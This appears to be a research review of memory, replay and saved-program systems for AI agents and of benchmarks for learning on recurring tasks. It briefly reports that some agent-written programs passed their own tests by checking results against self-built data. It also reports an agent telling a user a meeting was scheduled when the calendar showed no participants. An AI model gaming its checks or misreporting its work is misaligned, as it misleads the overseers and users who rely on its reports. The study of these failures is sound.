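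Replay also fails when the environment changes between runs. The phone agent in *Beyond Training* (2025) verifies each stored action before performing it. If the check fails, the ordinary agent takes over, and the system saves the new actions as an alternative path. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) used conditional replay in text adventure games, again with the model as a fallback. In the last four rounds of play, replay avoided 79–86% of the calls that generate actions. The experiment did not measure whether the agent would have scored higher by reasoning at every step.

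### Checking a recording before keeping it

Li (2026), in *PreAct*, tested how much it matters to check a program before storing it, for agents that operate software through the screen. In one task, the agent adds a contact named Emilia Gonzalez to a phone. After it succeeds, a model turns the run into a small program of states and actions. Each state has a condition, such as the form being open with a field for the first name, and the program performs the next action only if the condition holds. The names and number become parameters, so the program also works for other contacts. If a condition fails, the agent takes over from the current screen.

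Before storing a program, the system resets the phone and runs the program from the start, and the benchmark's evaluator checks whether the contact exists. Li ran each set of tasks twice with this check and twice without it, starting each pair of runs with an empty store. The table gives the average change in tasks solved from the first run to the second.

| Tasks | With the check | Without the check |
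|---|---|---|
| Phone (15) | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop (6) | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Web (12) | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the check, repetition made the agent worse on all three sets. Some programs ran to the last step and achieved nothing. One filled in the contact form and pressed Save, but no contact appeared, and the agent would have repeated that failure each time it reused the program. Checking conditions during the replay mattered less. It helped the agent complete about 0.7 more tasks on the phone, which could be chance, but the screen rarely changed unexpectedly in these short tasks, so the checks had little to catch.

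Most of the web tasks involved looking up a fact, such as the best-selling product of 2022, and the programs read it off a page that had since changed. The check correctly rejected about 83% of the programs, but this left the system with nothing to run. Li added a rule to call the agent in that case, which raised the second run's score to 6.25 tasks out of 12. This matched Muscle-Mem, a tool that replays recordings without checking them and calls the agent when a replay fails. The rule restored accuracy but saved nothing, because calling the agent costs as much as before.

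Successful replays of the web tasks were 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent. Creating and checking a program took an additional 162% of the original running time on the phone and 217% on the desktop. Li says the first repeat makes up for this extra time, but at the web replay speeds it would take two or three repeats.

The library didn't help with new tasks. On 30 unfamiliar desktop tasks, the agent solved 56% with it and about 67% without it, though the second figure comes from a single run. In one case, the system picked a program written for the Chrome browser to do a task in the Thunderbird email client, because both descriptions contained the words "open" and "message".

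Running a program twice is also unsafe if it sends an email or charges a card. Li suggests testing such programs in a sandbox, with a way to undo the action, or with a check that only reads the result. *EchoPath* (2026), which also records actions on a screen, allows a recording to be replayed only after an external check of what the run produced. It keeps recordings of failed runs for diagnosis.

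The retailer's report only reads the database, so repeating it does no harm. But it has no evaluator, so somebody would have to compare the first report with a few raw prices. That afternoon of work could prevent the 52 wrong reports in the example above.

### Running a saved program

Unlike a fixed list of actions, a program can calculate and branch. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, had an agent solve three recurring tasks in simulated phone apps, such as moving an alarm and switching off the others. A second agent read the transcripts and wrote a program for each task. Each step has one of three types. An EXECUTE step runs ordinary code. A DECIDE step asks a small model to choose from a fixed list of options, for example whether to move the alarm earlier or later. A GENERATE step lets a model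 write freely, but the text can never determine which step comes next.

On 30 new cases, the programs solved all 30 and the original agent solved 29. The median program run cost $0.000023 and took 0.6 seconds, compared with $0.0023 and 46 seconds for the agent. The program for removing old songs from a music library used no model. Each program took three to five minutes to make. Including the cost of the transcripts, the programs paid for themselves after 31 to 50 runs, or seven months to a year for a weekly report. An agent in regular use would produce the transcripts anyway, and without their cost the range falls to roughly 12 to 32 runs.

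García-Carrasco and colleagues also put all the transcripts for a task into a prompt and had a model write new code for each case. This also solved all 30 cases, but it cost three times as much as the original agent because the model had to read about 115,000 tokens per case.

The new cases had different users and data, but each type of request had already appeared in the transcripts, as it would for the retailer. Two of the three programs needed several transcripts to work reliably. With one transcript, the alarm program solved 4 of 10 cases and the song program solved 2 of 10. With three, both solved all 10. The third program, which follows artists on a music service, solved all 10 from one transcript. A single transcript may not show which details vary. A program written from the retailer's first Monday might hard-code that Monday's date and report the same week every time. FlashScript,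 a similar system that García-Carrasco and colleagues describe, had the same problem. Its programs worked much less well on new cases when written from one run alone than when written from a template of the request.

For prose skills, more examples had the opposite effect. When Zhong and colleagues gave the writer three example cases instead of one, accuracy on office tasks fell from 57% to 23%, probably because the instructions became more general and less useful. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a program can turn a detail that varies between cases into a parameter, whereas prose tends to leave it out.

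Some early programs passed their own tests for the wrong reasons. One built its own copy of the music data from the transcripts and checked its results against that copy. Another changed all the right settings but never reported the task as complete, which the apps required. García-Carrasco and colleagues fixed both problems by adding rules to the instructions for the agent that writes the programs.

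Sometimes an agent should not save a program for a task. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) reduced the task of requesting money through a payment app from 34 calls to 11, and the resulting program passed 15 of 21 tests. For another task, the system refused to create a program because the transcripts didn't determine exactly when to take an irreversible action.

### The weekly report without a model

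Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026), in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, describe a platform for tasks very much like the retailer's, in which people regularly rebuild a dashboard from new data. Its "zero-token data refresh" would work like this for the report:

1. On the first Monday, the agent writes a program that receives the data as input. The program may not contain any of the week's figures, and even a sentence such as "gadgets had the most reviews" must come from code that finds the largest group.
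2. The platform saves the program and a description of the data, including its columns.
3. On the second Monday, the platform checks whether all the original columns are still there. New ones don't matter.
4. If they are, it runs the program on the new rows. If any are missing, it asks the user to have the agent write a new version.

In a test on public data, the refresh worked in all 12 trials, with a median time of 0.08 seconds. However, Pedada and colleagues made the new data by shuffling the old rows and changing the numbers by up to 15%, so the column check couldn't fail. Among 24 tasks modelled on the company's own work, 18 used the refresh and six needed the model. With the platform's memory, 23 tasks succeeded, compared with 19 when users had to explain everything again, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was clearer in a study with 12 people, where repeating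 a task took 12 seconds instead of 165.

The refresh would handle some changes to the retailer's database better than others. If the owner renames the vrf column, the check fails and the agent runs again, using the formatting rules, tool settings and other things the platform keeps. If the retailer adds a product group in a new table, the program runs as usual and leaves the group out. If the electronics prices change from cents to dollars, every column is still there, so the check passes. The program still divides by 100 and reports that the average gadget costs 50 cents. An agent that looked at the raw prices might have noticed. An added rule, such as stopping when an average has more than doubled or halved in a week, would catch this error, but someone would have to anticipate that kind of error and add the rule beforehand.

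### Why code differs from written advice

A note in a prompt changes what a model is likely to do, but the model can still ignore it. In the earlier invented example, a model that had read the right note divided the prices by a hundred 95% of the time. If each week is independent, the chance that it does so on all 52 Mondays is about 7%, whereas a program that contains the division does it every time.

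This also makes code easier to test. An ordinary program gives the same result whenever it gets the same input, so one run shows what it does with that input. Testing a note means running a model with it several times, and the result applies only to that model. The test in *Memento-Skills* runs a revised skill on a single invented case, so it can catch a serious mistake but would usually miss one that occurs once in ten runs. The retailer could keep a copy of each week's data and run every new version of its program on all the copies, at almost no cost. A changed number in an old report would point to an error in either the new version or the old one.

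A test covers only the cases it includes, though, and a saved program can't handle every new request. If the manager asks to leave out refurbished items this week, the program needs an existing option for that, while an agent with a note can adapt. Both can be used together, with the program handling routine weeks and the agent using its notes to handle special requests and failed checks. If the manager wants a paragraph of commentary on the numbers, the program can compute the averages and call a model once to write it, instead of making the twelve calls that the first report took.

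## Do agents with memory get better at tasks that come back?

Some agents with memory get better at repeated tasks, but usually by much less than they could. The two most direct tests compare the same agent with and without its memory on the same problems. In both, keeping the raw record of earlier work did at least as well as most purpose-built memory systems. In the later test, the largest gains on familiar tasks came from saving one checked program per task.

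### Why ordinary benchmarks can't answer this

Ordinary benchmarks such as SWE-bench score an agent on one problem and reset it before the next, so they measure what the agent could already do. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) raises this objection to GAIA and similar tests. It argues that a test of learning has to follow an agent through a long sequence of tasks and check that it keeps its earlier abilities.

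Leaving the memory on while an agent works through an existing benchmark wouldn't fix this, because benchmark designers choose varied and independent problems, so the early ones teach little about the later ones. Asawa and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model could do well on such a sequence without learning anything.

Comparing early scores with late ones is also misleading, because the later problems may be harder. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured this with puzzles that return several times. An agent without memory scored 3 to 16 percentage points lower on the returns than on the first encounters, depending on the model. A memory that raised scores on the returns by less than this drop would have seemed not to help.

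An agent can solve an identical problem the second time by storing the answer, so its score won't show whether it learned how to do the task. A useful test needs related problems with something to learn that the model can't already know from training. It also needs a run of the same system on the same problems without memory.

### Six jobs with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench, the source of the retailer's awkward tables, is built this way. It has six tasks, each a series of problems in one environment, with 301 problems in total. Asawa and colleagues accepted a task only if a newcomer would score well below the maximum, the problems shared a hidden structure, and early problems revealed something useful for later ones. Two or three experts in the field then checked each task for realism.

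| Task | What an agent could learn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 questions about a database | What the tables and columns mean | Share of the query allowance left over, if the answer is right |
| 19 bug fixes in two Python projects | Where the code is and how to run the tests | Higher the fewer steps the agent takes, if the fix works |
| 90 scans of a radio band | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true occupied channels |
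| 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer | Growth rates that hold across its stores | One minus the relative error |
| 20 survival estimates for a fictional disease | How differently coded studies fit together | Improvement over a naive estimate |
| 120 hands of poker | The fixed habits of three opponents | Average profit per hand |

In the database task, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A right answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong one scores 0. One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent that already knows about g2_reviews and the vrf column needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that has to rediscover them needs two or three.

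After question 20, the database is migrated. The electronics data get a second price column with updated prices but keep the old one. The office products get a column for verified status, but only 70% of its rows have a value. One group's dates move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear. A table of product attributes gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it. Much of the old schema still works, so an agent that relies on its earlier notes can run its usual price query without an error and get an outdated answer.

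To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues define the gain on problem t as

gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

where r is the score of the same system on the same problem. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The tasks use different scales, so the normalised gain divides by the room for improvement:

ĝ = (r̄ with − r̄ without) / (r_max − r̄ without)

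Here r̄ is the average score and r_max is the highest possible score, or an expert estimate of it where there is no natural maximum. For example, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.05 out of 40 on the database questions with its history and 8.20 without it, so it gained 13.85 of a possible 31.80 points, or 43.6%.

A system can have a high gain and still do poor work. On the survival estimates, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did worse than the naive estimate, but its gain was about 16% because it did even worse without the notepad. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which compares every system with a fixed baseline, GPT-5.4 without history. Across the six tasks, the notepad system had a gain of 18.2% but a normalised reward of only 3.5%.

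### What the systems gained

Full history, the simplest system in the test, leaves every earlier problem in the prompt. The notepad system asks the model to keep notes, which the software inserts at the next step. Mem0 stores short facts and retrieves ten of them at a time, and ACE maintains a playbook of strategies. Claude Code and Codex worked through each task in one continuous conversation with compaction, so their results don't show how well either product's notes carry over to a new session.

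The table shows the normalised gain in percent for six of the 12 systems. The single-task figures are calculated from the raw totals that Asawa and colleagues publish. The cost is for one pass through all six tasks.

| System | All tasks | Sales | Database | Radio | Bug fixes | Survival | Poker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 71 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 3 | $30.4 |
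| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 65 | 44 | 35 | 6 | −13 | 7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 42 | 36 | 20 | 27 | −3 | −2 | $18.3 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 57 | 24 | 38 | 7 | −2 | −4 | $18.4 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 75 | 11 | 23 | 8 | 16 | −25 | $31.5 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 0 | $62.8 |

The other six systems gained between 6.2% and 19.5%. Even the best one, full history with Sonnet 4.6, achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

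Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the plain history beats dedicated memory systems holds for ACE and the notepad but not for Mem0, which gained as much as full history with the same model at the same cost. The margins of error are also wide (the 95% interval for full history with GPT-5.4 runs from about 11% to 29%), so the order of the top few systems could easily change.

Gains varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Nearly all the systems learned a lot in the sales forecasting task, where each year's data cover only one of the three stores and earlier years fill in the others. The agent's working folder also carries over in this task, so it can keep its code and even a trained forecasting model. In poker, gains were around zero, with one large loss. An opponent's habits are fixed, but the cards differ on every hand, and an agent has to infer the habits from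 noisy results.

The database questions are the closest match to the retailer's report. On these, Mem0 gained 36% and ACE only 7% with the same model, although a playbook like ACE's looks well suited to recording the quirks of one database. Much of the gain came from avoiding scores of zero, which agents without their history often got because they answered wrongly or used up their queries.

Asawa and colleagues also split the normalised gain into two parts to see when it arose. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when an agent has only older experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems, where the agent has already had some feedback on the new conditions. Full history and Claude Code gained mostly by adapting within a stretch of similar problems. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 retained the most across changes but adapted less. ACE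 and full history with GPT-5.4 carried almost nothing across a change. Stability is measured from few data points, because each stretch has only one first problem and the poker task has only five stretches in its 120 hands.

Two transcripts show what went wrong. In one sales run, the agent decided from a single year's score that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales for the next five years. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated them and forecast growth of about 16% a year. In a survival run, the agent had already met variables such as family history and education in earlier studies. When a later study left them out, it dismissed the patient groups that depended on them as belonging to a different study, and gave the same three numbers for all 28 groups. Both agents had relevant experience available, but the first gave the latest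 result too much weight and the second didn't apply what it had seen.

### Newer models

All 12 systems use models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with the company Snorkel AI still lists no others. Its figures differ somewhat from the paper's. Full history with Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code now tie at a gain of 24.1%, ACE is at 7.7%, and the notepad with GPT-5.4 has doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%. The ranking of memory designs is evidently sensitive to small changes in how the results are processed.

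Anthropic's November 2026 experiment tested newer models on the same database task. If its scores are on the benchmark's own scale, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each achieved 53% of the possible improvement by using notes. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, Opus 4.7 achieved 28% with its full history. But Opus 4.7 gained more raw points, 0.24 a question against 0.18 for Opus 5.5, because it started from only 0.15. So newer models seem to achieve a larger share of the possible improvement but have less room to improve. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different set-ups, and Anthropic's agents saw the correct solution after each question.

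In another test, Anthropic had its models play Slay the Spire, a card game, with and without a folder for notes. The notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This again suggests that better models benefit more from their notes, though the test covered only one game and Anthropic was reporting on its own models.

### Puzzles that return with new inputs

In Continual Learning Bench, the agent gets a different question each time about the same environment. The retailer's agent gets the same task each time with new data. Lenton and colleagues at Unify, a company that builds agent systems, tested a setup closer to the retailer's. They used ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles that *ArcMemo* also used. Software can generate any number of new grids for many of the puzzles' rules and check the answers.

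The main experiment is a stream of 200 puzzles with 25 rules, each used eight times. The rules come back in bursts. Half the returns come within about five puzzles of the rule's last appearance, and the longest gap is 141 puzzles. Every puzzle has a label that identifies its rule, so the agent doesn't have to recognise the rule from the grid. Each puzzle starts a new conversation, and the agent keeps only what its harness has saved.

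An agent starts each puzzle with one input grid and no examples of the rule. It can request up to eight example pairs and submit up to eight wrong answers, each of which uses one unit of a 16-unit budget. A puzzle it never solves counts as the full 16 units. An agent that remembers the rule can answer immediately and use none. Lenton and colleagues report the share of the budget used, so a puzzle that takes two examples and two wrong answers uses 25%.

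Let U be the average budget used by the agent with its memory, and U₀ the average for the same agent when the software wipes its memory before every puzzle. U* is what perfect memory would cost, namely U₀'s spending on the first visit to each rule and nothing after that. The learnable budget is the most that any memory could save,

Λ = U₀ − U*

and the share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / Λ

Suppose an agent without memory uses 24% of its budget on every puzzle. An agent with perfect memory would use 24% on one visit in eight and nothing on the others, an average of 3%, so the learnable budget is 21 points. If an agent's memory brings its average down to 17%, it has saved 7 of the 21 points, and L is one-third. L is negative if the memory makes the agent worse.

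After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. One uses new grids for the 25 familiar rules. The other uses 100 rules that the agent has never met. On each test they measure the share of the wiped agent's spending that the memory saves:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

A high S on familiar rules means the agent has retained them, while a high S on new rules means it has become better at this kind of puzzle in general.

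### Simple storage against the harness's own memory

The main comparison used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, and the more capable GLM-5.3 Flash. Both ran in prime-agent, an open harness with a memory the agent can write to.

Two simpler systems served as baselines. In the example cache, software saves the example pairs that the agent has paid for and shows them again for free when the rule returns, with no learning involved. The program library also has the model write a Python program for the rule. The software stores the program only if it reproduces all the examples, and runs it first when the rule comes back.

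The last row of the table is a system that trains Qwen's weights during the stream.

| What the agent keeps | Qwen: L | Qwen: S, familiar rules | Qwen: S, new rules | GLM: L | GLM: S, familiar rules | GLM: S, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the harness saves by default | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a request to save liberally | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
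| The same, with instructions to save a checked program per rule | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Example cache | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Changed weights | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – | – |

The harness with its default memory did worse than the example cache with both models. GLM's result on familiar rules varied between runs and averaged 0.25 over three complete repetitions, about half of what the cache saved. Changing the gaps between visits made little difference. On nine versions of the stream, from one rule at a time to a full shuffle, GLM did best with programs, then with cached examples, and worst with the default memory.

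GLM used much less of its budget when instructions told it to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it in a folder and look there first when the rule returned. In the second half of the stream, when all 25 rules had appeared at least once, GLM used 17.5% of its budget on a solved puzzle without memory and 13.6% with the default memory. With the instructions it used 4.6%, and the program library used 1.4%.

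Instructions can also improve an agent's work on the current puzzle, even without memory. To control for this, Lenton and colleagues gave the same instructions to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna but wiped its folder before every puzzle. Keeping the folder saved 8 to 13 percentage points more of the budget than wiping it, across the harnesses and settings they tried. That is nearly as much as the gain from keeping programs in the program library.

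However, the instructions came from people who knew what the test would require. A program that reproduces several example grids is also very likely to be right, and few office tasks can be checked as reliably.

### Why notes didn't help

The researchers then read what the harnesses had stored to find out why the default memories helped so little. In the case Lorica described, GLM in prime-agent had stored notes with a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness listed the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. When the right note was listed, GLM bought 0.88 examples per puzzle, used 10.6% of its budget and solved every puzzle. When it wasn't, GLM bought 2.11 examples per puzzle and used 23.7% of its budget, almost the same as with no memory. The harness chose which notes to list, so the two groups of puzzles may have differed in other ways, but the notes were evidently usable.

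With GPT-6 Luna, the researchers tested three harnesses, and each one failed at a different point.

By default, the prime-agent harness saves a note for the current session only, and the agent has to mark it as global for later sessions to see it. The harness's instructions explain this, but GPT-6 Luna didn't save a single global note in 600 sessions. Some of prime-agent's add-ons, including one for reviewing its memory, also failed to load because of how the researchers had set up the harness. After fixing this, they replayed several hundred puzzles with GLM and Qwen and found no difference beyond chance.

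The second harness, hermes-agent, wrote notes and loaded them on at least 174 of the 175 returns at every level of reasoning effort. The notes were mostly general advice about solving puzzles, which didn't reduce the agent's spending. At low effort, some files were about specific puzzles, and the agent received such a file on 46 returns. It solved only 52% of those puzzles, compared with 81% of the others. The files didn't necessarily cause the lower rate. The harness looks for new lessons only after a long stretch of tool calls, so it probably wrote most of these files about the hardest puzzles.

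The third, openclaw, has a scheduled consolidation step, also called dreaming. Before this step moves a note into the file that every session loads, the agent's searches must have found the note several times, with at least three different queries. No note ever met that condition. In the sessions the researchers could inspect, an earlier correct answer never came back when its puzzle returned. Most of the agent's few searches failed because the researchers had not configured the search function, but in a shorter test with it switched on, the harness still moved no notes into that file.

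A message after each puzzle asking the agent to save anything useful helped two of the three agents. At high effort, prime-agent spent 42% less than the wiped agent on familiar rules, and hermes-agent spent 18% less, which could be chance. Openclaw spent 7% less, also within chance. It had written 84 notes, 50 of them named after a puzzle, but it opened the right one on only one of the 131 returns that the researchers could check. It had no instruction telling it where to look.

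With the full instructions about saving and reusing programs, all three harnesses saved between 62% and 72% on familiar rules. So the software could store and retrieve what the agent needed, but the agent had lacked guidance on what to save and where to find it later. Similarly, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 did much better on the database questions after being told to read its notes first. Lenton and colleagues note that stronger models may need less of this guidance, and most of their runs used fairly small models.

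### Training against notes

Weight training was the only method that clearly helped on new rules. Lenton and colleagues used a method called DAgger, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one:

1. Qwen works on a puzzle in the harness.
2. At each point where Qwen had to act, the researchers ask GLM what it would have done. GLM also has a page of advice on playing well, which Qwen never sees.
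3. Between puzzles, a training program adjusts a LoRA adapter so that Qwen becomes more likely to reply as GLM did. It uses all the puzzles so far, apart from one in ten that it holds back.
4. The program keeps the new adapter only if it predicts GLM's replies better on the puzzles it held back.

On new rules, the trained model used 29% less of its budget than the untrained one and solved 47 to 52 puzzles out of 100, compared with 13 to 26 for the untrained model. On familiar rules it used 57% less, close to the program library's saving. It had not measurably forgotten the rules it had gone longest without, probably because every round of training included all the earlier puzzles.

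Part of the gain on new rules came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen often failed to write an action that the harness could read, and it did better without the harness, using about 73% of its budget on new rules instead of 85%. The trained model used 60%, a saving of about 17% compared with Qwen without a harness. Some of the rest came from good habits. Untrained Qwen submitted an answer before seeing any example on 35% of the new puzzles, and the trained model never did. When the researchers gave the untrained model GLM's page of advice, it saved 9%.

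The training was also expensive for 200 puzzles. It took 263 hours of GPU time, which cost $1,182, plus $71 for GLM's replies, and only 25 of the 177 training rounds changed the adapter. Two methods that didn't depend on copying GLM's replies in this way, one of them reinforcement learning from Qwen's own results, didn't learn reliably. GLM solved more than 90 of the 100 new puzzles without any memory or training, so anyone who can use GLM would get more from using it directly than from training Qwen on its replies.

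Comparing notes with training is fairer when both have the same teacher. In one version, GLM worked through the whole stream with the instructions and wrote notes, which Qwen then used. Qwen also had the instructions, but it saved only 34% on familiar rules. A check of the last 50 puzzles showed some of the reasons. Qwen opened the right program in 30 of them, and the program was correct for 27, but Qwen solved only 17. In two cases, it ran a correct program on a grid it had copied wrongly.

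In another version, the researchers put everything GLM had stored, 71 files and about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's prompt. This saved 64% on familiar rules, slightly more than training did. On new rules it saved 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. So on returning tasks, a small model with the right text in its prompt did about as well as one with changed weights.

Some of that limit comes from the test, because an agent has to see at least one example of a new rule before it can know what the rule is. GLM used 1.86 of its 2.60 units per new puzzle on examples, which no notes could have replaced. In another experiment, researchers gave GLM a ready-made library of the 131 basic operations from which the familiar rules were built. GLM used the library in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and saved nothing. When asked to build such a library itself, it produced 75 functions, but only one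 appeared in more than one program.

Training on more varied work helped further. When the model learned from two people's streams at once, with different rules in each, the saving on new rules rose from 29% to 40%. With four streams it was 39% at first, and 46% after the researchers retrained the model from scratch on all the data. This could matter to a provider that serves many customers, but the puzzles contained no private data, so the experiment did not test whether one customer's data could leak to another.

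### What each test can show

AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues, arranges tasks to test whether doing one helps with another. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes its controlled streams of coding, deep research and language-reasoning tasks, which test memory and the ability to combine experience from several tasks. Agents also go through the same stream a second time. According to Lenton and colleagues, AgentCL measures how well an agent learns new things, how well it retains old ones, and how far what it learns generalises. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* applies a similar idea to machine-learning research, where each task is a whole cycle of proposing, running and choosing between experiments.

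| Test | What comes back | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | New problems in the same environment, sometimes after a change | Whether experience helps with realistic work, and whether it survives a change | Whether changing the weights would work better; how memory holds up over hundreds of returns |
| Continual-ARC | The same rule with a new input | Whether an agent kept a method or only an answer; how notes compare with training | What happens when a rule changes; whether the results apply outside puzzles |
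| AgentCL | The same problems, in a second pass | Whether experience from several tasks combines | Whether an agent that succeeds the second time learned the method or stored the answer |

Asawa and colleagues and Lenton and colleagues both found that an agent with access to its own past can do better on repeated tasks, but that memory software often fails to achieve this improvement. In one test, the full unprocessed history matched or outperformed the specialised memory systems, and in the other, a cache of unprocessed old examples outperformed the harness's default memory. These results are consistent with the finding by Luo and by He and colleagues that processed memories lose information, but they may partly reflect the size of the tests. The 40 database questions largely fit in one conversation, while the retailer's thread would keep growing from week to week.

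They also agree that the gains were largest where the agent could reuse something stable, such as growth rates or a program for a puzzle, and smallest where it had to draw a general lesson from noisy results. The retailer's facts about tables and cents are stable too.

But these agents, like Anthropic's, usually found out whether they were right, and the retailer's agent would not. The exception in Continual Learning Bench is the survival estimation task, where the agent never sees its score between studies. Four of the six systems in the table above gained 7% or less on that task, but it is also difficult for other reasons, so the lack of feedback may not be the cause. Neither test measures how much a memory built on unchecked reports would help.

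## When does memory make an agent worse?

Memory makes an agent worse when a stored entry causes a mistake it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the retailer switches its electronics prices from cents to dollars. An agent without memory prints a few raw prices and will probably notice the change. An agent with the note about cents has no reason to check, so it still divides by a hundred, as a saved program would.

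### How a memory ages

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tests ten memory systems in simulated deployments, such as a personal planner or a project knowledge base. Each deployment lasts 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. Early sessions contain facts that the agent will need, and later ones change some of those facts or add similar facts about other people and projects. At ten points between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions and a program checks the answers. At session 30 of some runs, the researchers also replace the model that maintains the memory.

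They distinguish four kinds of ageing:

- **Compression:** the system drops facts as it writes and rewrites its memory. The measure is the share of facts missing at the end.
- **Interference:** similar entries crowd out the right one. The measure is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in the memory.
- **Revision:** the agent gives an old value after a fact has changed. The measure is the share of changed facts for which it does so.
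- **Maintenance:** a routine operation, such as a change of model, removes facts. The measure is the additional share lost compared with a run without the operation.

The table gives the losses, in percent, for five of the systems running on GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
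| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| Notes that the agent manages itself | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Running summary | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

The raw store keeps every fact, but its search often misses the right one or returns an old version. The consolidated memory keeps up with changes but loses most of the facts that stay the same. A better model helps only with the steps the model performs itself. Self-managed notes lost 76% of the facts with the older GPT-4o mini and 9% with the better model, while interference in the raw store was 37% with both.

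A newer model can also damage a memory that an older one kept well. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidated memory from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost an additional 64% of its facts.

Interference between similar entries is hard to notice from an agent's answers. As these entries accumulated, the agent searching raw conversations rarely replied that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. The prompt asked for only a value, which discouraged "don't know" replies. But the agents did even worse when the question was part of a task, such as drafting an email to "my gym", and most of the wrong drafts still looked complete.

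To find out which part of a memory system is failing, the researchers measured accuracy three times on the same questions. Let A₁ be the accuracy with the agent's own memory, A₂ the accuracy when a perfect search picks entries from that memory, and A₃ the accuracy when the model gets the relevant passages of the original conversations. Then

search error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

error in using the text = 1 − A₃

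If an agent scored 50%, 80% and 95%, for example, better search could recover up to 30 points and a better reader at most 5. One way to improve search is to label each entry with its user or project and search only the matching entries, so that a query about one client's budget never returns another's.

### Facts that go out of date

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested whether outdated memory can be worse than none. The agent has to pick a tool for each of 160 tasks, and at some point the right tool changes without warning, as with the migrated database in Continual Learning Bench. One version of the test is a simulation, another uses real data files, and a third replaces the tools with a user's preferences. The scores are the share of tasks solved after the change.

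| What changed | Memory that keeps every entry | No memory | Memory that retires contradicted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right tool (simulated) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| The right tool (real files) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The user's preferences | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

They also derive a condition for this kind of harm. Let ξ be the chance that the search returns the outdated entry, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does worse than no memory whenever

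ξη > b

If the harness loads a harmful note into every prompt (ξ = 1) and the agent follows it 95% of the time, the rest of the memory would have to be extremely useful to make up for the harm.

In the tool tests, replacing old entries with new ones scored no better than keeping everything. The replacement method saved only successful experiences, and the agent had few of those while it kept following an outdated entry, so the outdated entry stayed.

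The TEPA system counts failures as well. It tracks how often later evidence has supported an entry (s) and contradicted it (f), and retires the entry if

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2) < 0.3

after at least five observations. On its own, this rule is slow to give up a well-established fact, since an entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions. A second rule therefore retires an entry when only about a third or fewer of its recent uses succeeded. Retired entries go into an archive, where people can inspect them and the system can restore them if the old conditions return.

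These three tests used fixed programs in place of a language model, so they show how stale entries affect an agent that follows them, but not how often real models do so. In a test with a real model and plainly stated facts, TEPA answered 89% of simple questions correctly, the same as replacing old values with new ones. It answered only 4% correctly when the questions required linking several facts.

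In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on small calendar, task-list and mail services. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting, listing the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests`. The agent's prompt contains the new tool definition, but the agent still fills in `attendees` for the next meeting. The service accepts the request and ignores the unknown field. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled, but the calendar shows no participants.

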